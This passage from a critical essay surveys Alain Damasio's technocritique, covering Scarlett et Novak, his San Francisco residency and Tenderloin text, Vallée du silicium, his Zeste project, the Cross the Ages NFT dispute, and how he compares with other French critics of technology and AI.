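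Vladimir Steyaert adapted the story for the stage in 2023, and Mondot (2023) previewed the production in *Nos vies hackées*. In this version, Scarlett films and identifies the pursuers but cannot stop them, and Novak takes the loss like the end of a love affair. Steyaert represented the techno-cocoon as a cube with images from the phone projected onto it. He told Mondot that he was in no position to be a technophobe, since he was glued to his own phone all day.

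The story shows that users gain real power from their devices. Scarlett makes Novak a better runner and opens doors for him, but he loses this power when he loses the phone. Damasio told EPS et Société that any machine people cannot tinker with, repair or sabotage means a massive loss of autonomy for its users. This rule is too strict, because hardly anyone can repair a hearing aid, yet its wearer is still better off with it. It would be fairer to ask what happens when the machine fails. Novak does badly on that test, partly because the shops where he lives don't take cash, so he can't buy food without his phone.

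Relying on an assistant may also weaken the skills it replaces. A speaker in La Grande Conversation's *Aux miroirs de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) cites an MIT preprint on the "cognitive debt" that builds up when people leave their writing to ChatGPT. The study, which was not available to Damasio in 2021, tested for the kind of loss he describes, but it is suggestive at best because it covered 54 people writing essays.

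The name Scarlett comes from Scarlett Johansson, who voices an AI in Spike Jonze's film *Her*. Damasio told the CNLJ that a natural interface was the Grail of the big technology companies. He thought the AI of the time could not yet recognize intentions in a voice well enough for proper conversation. AI has since largely overcome this problem. In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that responded to a speaker's tone, and then withdrew one of its voices after Johansson complained that it sounded like her.

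### What does he want people to do?

Damasio published *Scarlett et Novak* mainly because he thought it would work in class. He suggested to the CNLJ that teachers ask pupils what they would miss without a phone and have them count how often they check their messages. In *EPS et Société*, he added that children should learn what a Skinner box is, the cage in which a laboratory animal presses a lever for food, and why unpredictable rewards keep the animal pressing. Apps use unpredictable rewards in the same way to keep people using them.

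This is sensible, but his own click on the football page shows its limits. His stricter advice relies less on willpower at the moment of temptation. He recommends having only one way into the network, such as email, using free software, spending one day a week without any technology, and giving up the smartphone.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli has a good answer to the last of these. The title of Casilli (2024), *Digital 'detox' is a form of class privilege*, indicates that he thinks disconnecting is easier for some people than for others. A famous novelist can let people reach him through his publisher, whereas a delivery rider gets work through an app. In the interview, which Le Nouvel Obs (2024) published, Casilli proposes defending intelligent uses of technology politically instead of retreating into technophobic talk. He cites a 1983 ruling in which Germany's constitutional court recognised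 people's right to decide what others do with their data.

Damasio's claim that he is not a technophobe is mostly convincing. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French anti-industrial group, rejects technology more fully, calling the smartphone a "cyber-prosthesis" grafted onto people who no longer live but merely function. Damasio also says that people live inside a "machine-world", but he wants schools to teach how digital tools can emancipate as well as how they alienate. He told Kempf that the internet should become a public service, a worldwide common good like air and water, which he would be unlikely to want if he feared it. A public service would also benefit delivery riders, who gain nothing when someone else gives up their phone.

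His other collective remedy is to have places where people can practise living differently. School is one of the few that everybody passes through, and he wants more group work there, before university leaves students on their own. For adults he imagines *zones autogouvernées*, self-governed zones on land that people occupy or buy, each with its own rules and linked to the others like an archipelago. He does not expect to overthrow capitalism in one go, because it uses people's desires too well. He thinks that visitors to the zones will like what they find and want to live that way themselves. The historian Jérôme Baschet, though closer to Damasio than to Damasio's left-wing critics, objects in *L'inacceptable inacceptable* that the image of an archipelago makes free places look like tiny islands lost in an ocean of commerce.

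## What did San Francisco change, and what has he done since?

In April and May 2022, after years of criticising Silicon Valley from France, Damasio lived in San Francisco as a guest of Villa Albertine, an institution of the French Embassy in the United States. With support from the French government and the Albertine Foundation, it invites writers, artists and researchers to the country for one to three months to work on their own projects. According to *From Inspiration to Creation*, Villa Albertine's catalogue of works from these stays, it accepts one application in ten and has hosted 372 people since 2021.

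Damasio said in his Villa Albertine profile that it was easy to criticise from afar, but that he had to be in San Francisco to understand why the public was so keen on an all-digital world. He hoped to meet the heads of the big companies and to teach a masterclass at Berkeley or Stanford. He was also curious about the city's dissenters, such as artists and people protesting against the housing prices that the tech industry had driven up.

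Damasio also wanted an English-language publisher for *La Horde du Contrevent*, which Dickow had already translated, and called finding one his "top priority" professionally. He was discussing film and television adaptations of his novels as well. Although he came as a critic of the tech industry, he hoped to use some of its tools, and his discussions included MOA, an augmented-reality app for telling stories.

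On 26 April he spoke publicly with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist often described as the founder of virtual reality. City Lights, the San Francisco bookshop and publisher, hosted the evening with La Volte and Villa Albertine. *Alain Damasio in Conversation with Jaron Lanier* (Villa Albertine, 2022) lists literature, politics, technology and the creative process as the topics. Lanier was a good choice because he criticises the technology industry from the inside, and one of his books gives ten arguments for deleting social media accounts.

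The two men disagree about the remedy, at least in principle. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), Lanier argued that companies should pay people for the data they collect from them. Damasio would rather take the internet out of the market and run it as a public service. Payment would also give people a reason to leave more traces, which Damasio, judging by *Les Furtifs*, would not want.

### The Tenderloin

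Two days after that evening, Damasio finished *Love Me Tenderloin*, a text for the magazine *States* about the Tenderloin, San Francisco's poorest neighbourhood. In it, he walks through the district with Lisa Ruth, a historian and local activist. He sees a man dragging his wheelchair forward with one foot, and two others heating crack in tin foil. Twitter's headquarters is two blocks away. He asks how such wealth can exist beside such poverty without an insurrection, and why he accepts it himself.

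His answer is that people have lost their ties to one another, and he calls this "perhaps the heart of my technocritique". He argues that companies have an interest in moving human contact onto screens, because they can profit from the data people produce when they talk through an app but earn nothing when people talk in the street. Contact on screens is safer and more distant, and people get out of the habit of facing anyone unlike themselves. Eventually, they see a homeless man's pain and feel nothing, because it reaches them as one more piece of information. In one of the text's few links to AI, Damasio compares them to the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, for whom pain is only a name for data.

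This extends his earlier account of the techno-cocoon, in which comfort drains people's anger about their own lives. He now argues that comfort also drains the sympathy that might make them angry about other people's lives. The argument applies to Mark Zuckerberg as much as to a psychotic man in a wheelchair, and Damasio includes himself in it.

But this is a weak explanation of the Tenderloin. Damasio himself mentions more direct causes, including the closing of psychiatric hospitals, which he blames on Ronald Reagan, and fentanyl, a drug fifty times stronger than heroin. He also quotes the French philosopher Jean Baudrillard on the number of people who eat, sing and talk alone in the streets of New York. Baudrillard published that in 1986, before smartphones and Facebook. If American streets were already so lonely, screens have at most made the loneliness worse.

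The argument is better at explaining why rich people tolerate such misery next door, but the rich lived close to the poor long before the internet. Damasio concedes that his hypothesis is partial. He sets aside the Puritan view of wealth as a sign of God's favour, and a counterculture that put personal freedom ahead of equality. Both are older than the digital economy and could explain much of what he saw.

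His arithmetic is also loose. He thinks 1 per cent of one local billionaire's wealth would probably be enough to treat the people he saw, or at least to protect them. But his contacts told him the city already spends $80,000 a year on each homeless person, with little success. At that rate, 1 per cent of a billion dollars, or $10 million, would cover 125 people for one year. A richer donor could help more people, but by Damasio's own figures, the way the city spends its money must be part of the problem.

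He also reads too much into the American term "non-profit organization". He thinks it shows that Americans treat profit as the norm and define everything else against it. In France, he says, people would call such a group an NGO. But "non-governmental organisation" also defines a group by what it is not, and French associations routinely describe themselves as *à but non lucratif*, or not for profit.

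The best part of the text is about Mona Caron's mural *Windows Into The Tenderloin*. She painted it slowly, asking passers-by what they would like to see there. One panel shows the neighbourhood's past and another its present, with portraits of real residents. The last panel, labelled "another way", shows the same people with shared gardens, a small fish farm, shops that give things away and housing everyone can afford. Caron wanted to show the neighbourhood improving without its population changing, and she preferred ideas that residents could carry out and maintain themselves.

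Damasio notices that the mural has no skyscrapers or flying cars, and that its sky has only some birds and a hot-air balloon. He finds this utopia credible because it came from the people who live there. It is also more concrete than most of what he had proposed before. He adds that it would need a small share of the Bay Area's wealth and protection from drugs and corruption. He does not explain who would collect that share, which would require discussing taxes and city government.

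### *Vallée du silicium*

Seuil published *Vallée du silicium* (a literal translation of "Silicon Valley") on 12 April 2024, as the first book in a series with Villa Albertine. It contains seven literary chronicles and a science-fiction story. The chronicles describe Apple's headquarters, the districts devastated by drugs, and people Damasio met on the way. He writes about the spread of AI, the art of coding, virtual worlds, driverless cars and the future of the human body. Gallimard published the 2025 paperback in its science-fiction list, although most of the book is an essay.

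In *Vallée du silicium*, Damasio writes that the present age "furiously" lacks "an art of living with technologies". By this he means knowing what to let in and what to filter out, disconnecting without apology, and setting one's own rhythm of use instead of leaving it to an algorithm. He wants technology to increase people's abilities where they choose it, and he coins the word *empuissantement* for this, from *puissance*, the capacity to do something oneself. For example, somebody who has learned a city's streets instead of relying on a phone for directions can still find their way when the battery is flat.

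Damasio wants a relation to AI that is *ni brute ni soumise*, neither brutal nor submissive. The phrase seems to play on the name of a French feminist movement, Ni putes ni soumises ("Neither whores nor submissives"). His earlier *Scarlett et Novak* contains an example of what he means by submissive. "Brutal" is less clear. It could mean giving a machine curt orders and accepting whatever it returns, or it could mean refusing AI outright, in which case he would be warning some of his own admirers.

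The interest in coding is also a change of emphasis. In his earlier interviews, he mostly described people who build websites as designers of traps. Calling code an art puts them closer to novelists. *Quelques réflexions sur l'ouvrage d'Alain Damasio*, a set of teaching notes from the Académie de Rennes, an education authority, makes a similar comparison, saying that AI seems to give people a creator's power, much like that of a writer working in language. The notes also warn that AI may make ways of life more uniform and turn people into links in a larger system who cannot see what they contribute to it. The notes discuss Damasio together with the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, who held that a technology is both poison and remedy, so it is hard to tell which warnings are Damasio's.

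Driverless cars are a difficult subject for him because much of his advice in the 2010s was about doing without things. He can do without a smartphone, but a pedestrian who owns no phone still has to share the street with a car that an AI is driving. A city or a state has to decide whether the car should be there, because individuals can't settle that by changing how they live.

In 2017 he mostly treated advanced AI as a religious fantasy, but by 2024 he was asking how to live with it. San Francisco may not have caused this shift. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after he left and well over a year before the book came out. Anyone writing about AI in that period had to deal with a chatbot that millions of people were already using.

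The art of living is less new, since it closely resembles the "technological epicureanism" he had already recommended when *Scarlett et Novak* came out. In 2026 he was still warning EPS et Société about Big Mother and about machines that their users cannot repair. He seems to have kept his old argument and added a more welcoming vocabulary to it.

The formula also leaves out the questions that matter most to other writers, such as whether companies should pay novelists for the books they use to train AI, and what a publisher should do with a manuscript that a machine helped to write. It covers how a reader should behave towards an AI, but not what a government should forbid.

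Villa Albertine says the book "was met with great acclaim" in spring 2024 and that an Italian translation is on the way. Its praise is weak evidence, because it hosted Damasio, supported the work after his stay and shares the series with Seuil. The teaching notes and the paperback, which came out quickly, are better evidence that the book found readers.

The sociologist Olivier Alexandre, another French visitor, studied Silicon Valley from 2015 to 2022 through observation and interviews. Abélès (2024) reviews the resulting book, *La Tech*, in *Jobs, Bezos, Musk, and the Rest*, and stresses that the entrepreneurs in hooded sweatshirts are workers who often face fierce competition in a very unequal world. Such people barely appear in Damasio's Tenderloin text, where tech workers are moguls or 22-year-olds earning $15,000 a month. On the word of one acquaintance, Damasio traces social networks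 back to the social difficulties of the men who founded them. Two months can be enough for a vivid account of a street, but his claims about what a whole industry does to human relations need longer research like Alexandre's.

### Zeste, Rome and a return to San Francisco

Damasio had begun trying out his own alternative before he went to California. In 2021 he created Zeste in the Alps. Villa Medici (2025) describes it as a zone of "social, terrestrial, and enchanted experimentation". People attend workshops and seminars there to explore their sensory and artistic connections to the living world.

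He also started the École des vivants ("School of the Living"), which seems to belong to the same project. Festival d'Avignon's *Transmit the living*, an interview with the news site Mediapart and its journal *La Revue du Crieur*, presents him as the founder, while CentraleSupélec calls him a co-founder. The school aims to beat capitalism "on the ground of desire". This aim follows from his idea of the techno-cocoon. If companies win people over by giving them what they want, a rival way of life has to be attractive as well as virtuous, and people need somewhere to try it.

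However, a workshop is a weak test of that idea, because the people who sign up are presumably half convinced already and go home at the end. Zeste would be stronger evidence if many of them changed how they lived afterwards, or if it attracted people who had never read Damasio.

His other recent residency was closer to pure fiction. From 19 October to 4 November 2025, he was a guest of the Villa Medici in Rome, which houses the French Academy. According to Villa Medici, he set out to imagine the building in 2080, including who would live there, if anyone, what would grow in the gardens, and which ghosts and creatures would occupy the rooms. He planned to read the result aloud, with some humour. The project fits his view that utopias should start from a real place, as Caron's mural does.

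A year later he was due back in San Francisco, one week after the English edition of *La Horde* came out. Litquake (2026), the city's literary festival, scheduled him to speak with Dickow at Telegraph Hill Books on 20 October, with the translator Edward Gauvin as moderator. Villa Albertine was again a partner. The professional goal he had set himself in 2022 had taken more than four years to achieve.

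### Cross the Ages and the NFT dispute

The most awkward item in his record is Cross the Ages, a digital card game. In The Big Whale's *Sami Chlagou (Cross The Ages)*, an interview about the game's release, co-creator Sami Chlagou says a collective of well-known writers produced the story in seven chapters. He names Damasio and Pablo Servigne, a French author known for books on the collapse of industrial society. The cards are based on NFTs, or non-fungible tokens. An NFT is an entry in a blockchain, a database kept by many computers, that records who owns a digital item. Owners can sell these entries, often for cryptocurrency, and some people buy them only to resell at a higher price.

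The activist site Paris-luttes.info attacked Damasio for taking part, in an article on NFTs and cryptocurrencies. It is unclear whether he has answered.

The charge has some force. Damasio objects to companies that turn ordinary activity into something they can sell, and NFTs can turn a card game into a market. A public blockchain also keeps a lasting, visible record of every transfer, even if owners use pseudonyms. That conflicts with his sympathy for the furtifs, the creatures he invented that survive by avoiding being seen.

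Damasio could fairly reply that he wrote fiction and did not design the market. Chlagou says the game's central question is whether people will manage to work together on Earth, a theme Damasio might well want to present to players. He had gone into video games with Dontnod for much the same reason. But a player could enjoy *Remember Me* without trading anything, whereas The Big Whale presents this game primarily as an NFT project.

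This weakens him as an example to follow, because he has often insisted that people can refuse, and nobody forced him to write for Cross the Ages. It doesn't make his arguments about tracking or dependence wrong. He would be easier to judge if he or the company explained how much he wrote and on what terms.

### Is he France's leading technocritic?

Damasio's own claim is narrower, because he compares himself only with other French science-fiction authors, not with philosophers or sociologists. Villa Medici calls him "a leading French science fiction writer", where "leading" applies to his fiction. The French state has also honoured his writing by making him a knight of the Order of Arts and Letters.

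The case for the larger title rests on his audience. Hundreds of thousands of people have bought novels in which he works out his ideas about control, and few scholars of technology can expect similar sales. He has also supplied memorable terms, such as "techno-cocoon" and "Big Mother," that are easier to use in an argument than most academic ones.

The ideas behind those words are less distinctive. In 2022 the philosopher Pierre Cassou-Noguès published *La Bienveillance des machines* ("The Benevolence of Machines"), about how digital technology changes people without their noticing. The title almost describes Big Mother, and Delannay calls the book brilliant in a review of the same name. Éric Sadin, another French philosopher, attacked the spread of Silicon Valley's model in *La Silicolonisation du monde* (2016), six years before Damasio's residency. The historian François Jarrige had traced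 the longer tradition of resistance to machines in *Technocritiques* (2014).

That tradition extends beyond France. Alexandre (2026), in *Les ruses de la raison numérique*, reviews Sébastien Broca's study of the critics of big tech and opens with the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale, who in 1995 called for a revival of the Luddites, the English workers who broke machines. Damasio thinks the techno-cocoon he criticises began at roughly the same time as this criticism.

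Other writers also go further than he does on politics and institutions. *La sommation technologique* (Regnauld, 2026) has a chapter on French "technofascism" and another on "technical democracy", which bears on the question of who gets to decide, raised by the driverless car. A third chapter, "Troubles dans la technocritique" ("Trouble in technocriticism"), shows that even the label is under discussion. The sociologist Dominique Boullier has written about the gap between the speed of technology and society's ability to understand and regulate it. La Vie des idées (2026) calls Boullier a critical technophile with constructive solutions, a reminder that one can criticise the industry without living as Damasio does.

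AI itself has many critics. Olivier Ertzscheid, who teaches information science in Nantes, has blogged about the web for years. In *L'Intelligence artificielle comme nécrotechnie*, Ertzscheid (2026) calls AI a "necrotechnology" and says that it can't be undone. The philosopher Frédéric Neyrat published *Traumachine*, on AI and "techno-fascism", in September 2026. Vo (2026) writes in *Bifurquer, malgré et contre l'IA (peut-être même avec)* that Neyrat looks beyond the uses of AI to the kind of imagination that emerges from its technical workings. Casilli and Alombert, with their arguments about class and collective ownership, have at least as good a claim to attention as Ertzscheid or Neyrat.

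"Best-known" is therefore easier to defend than "leading". Damasio probably reaches more people than anyone else on this list, and his novels are the place to start for a reader who wants to feel what a control society is like. The academics are usually better guides to how AI systems work, who labours on them and what the law could do.
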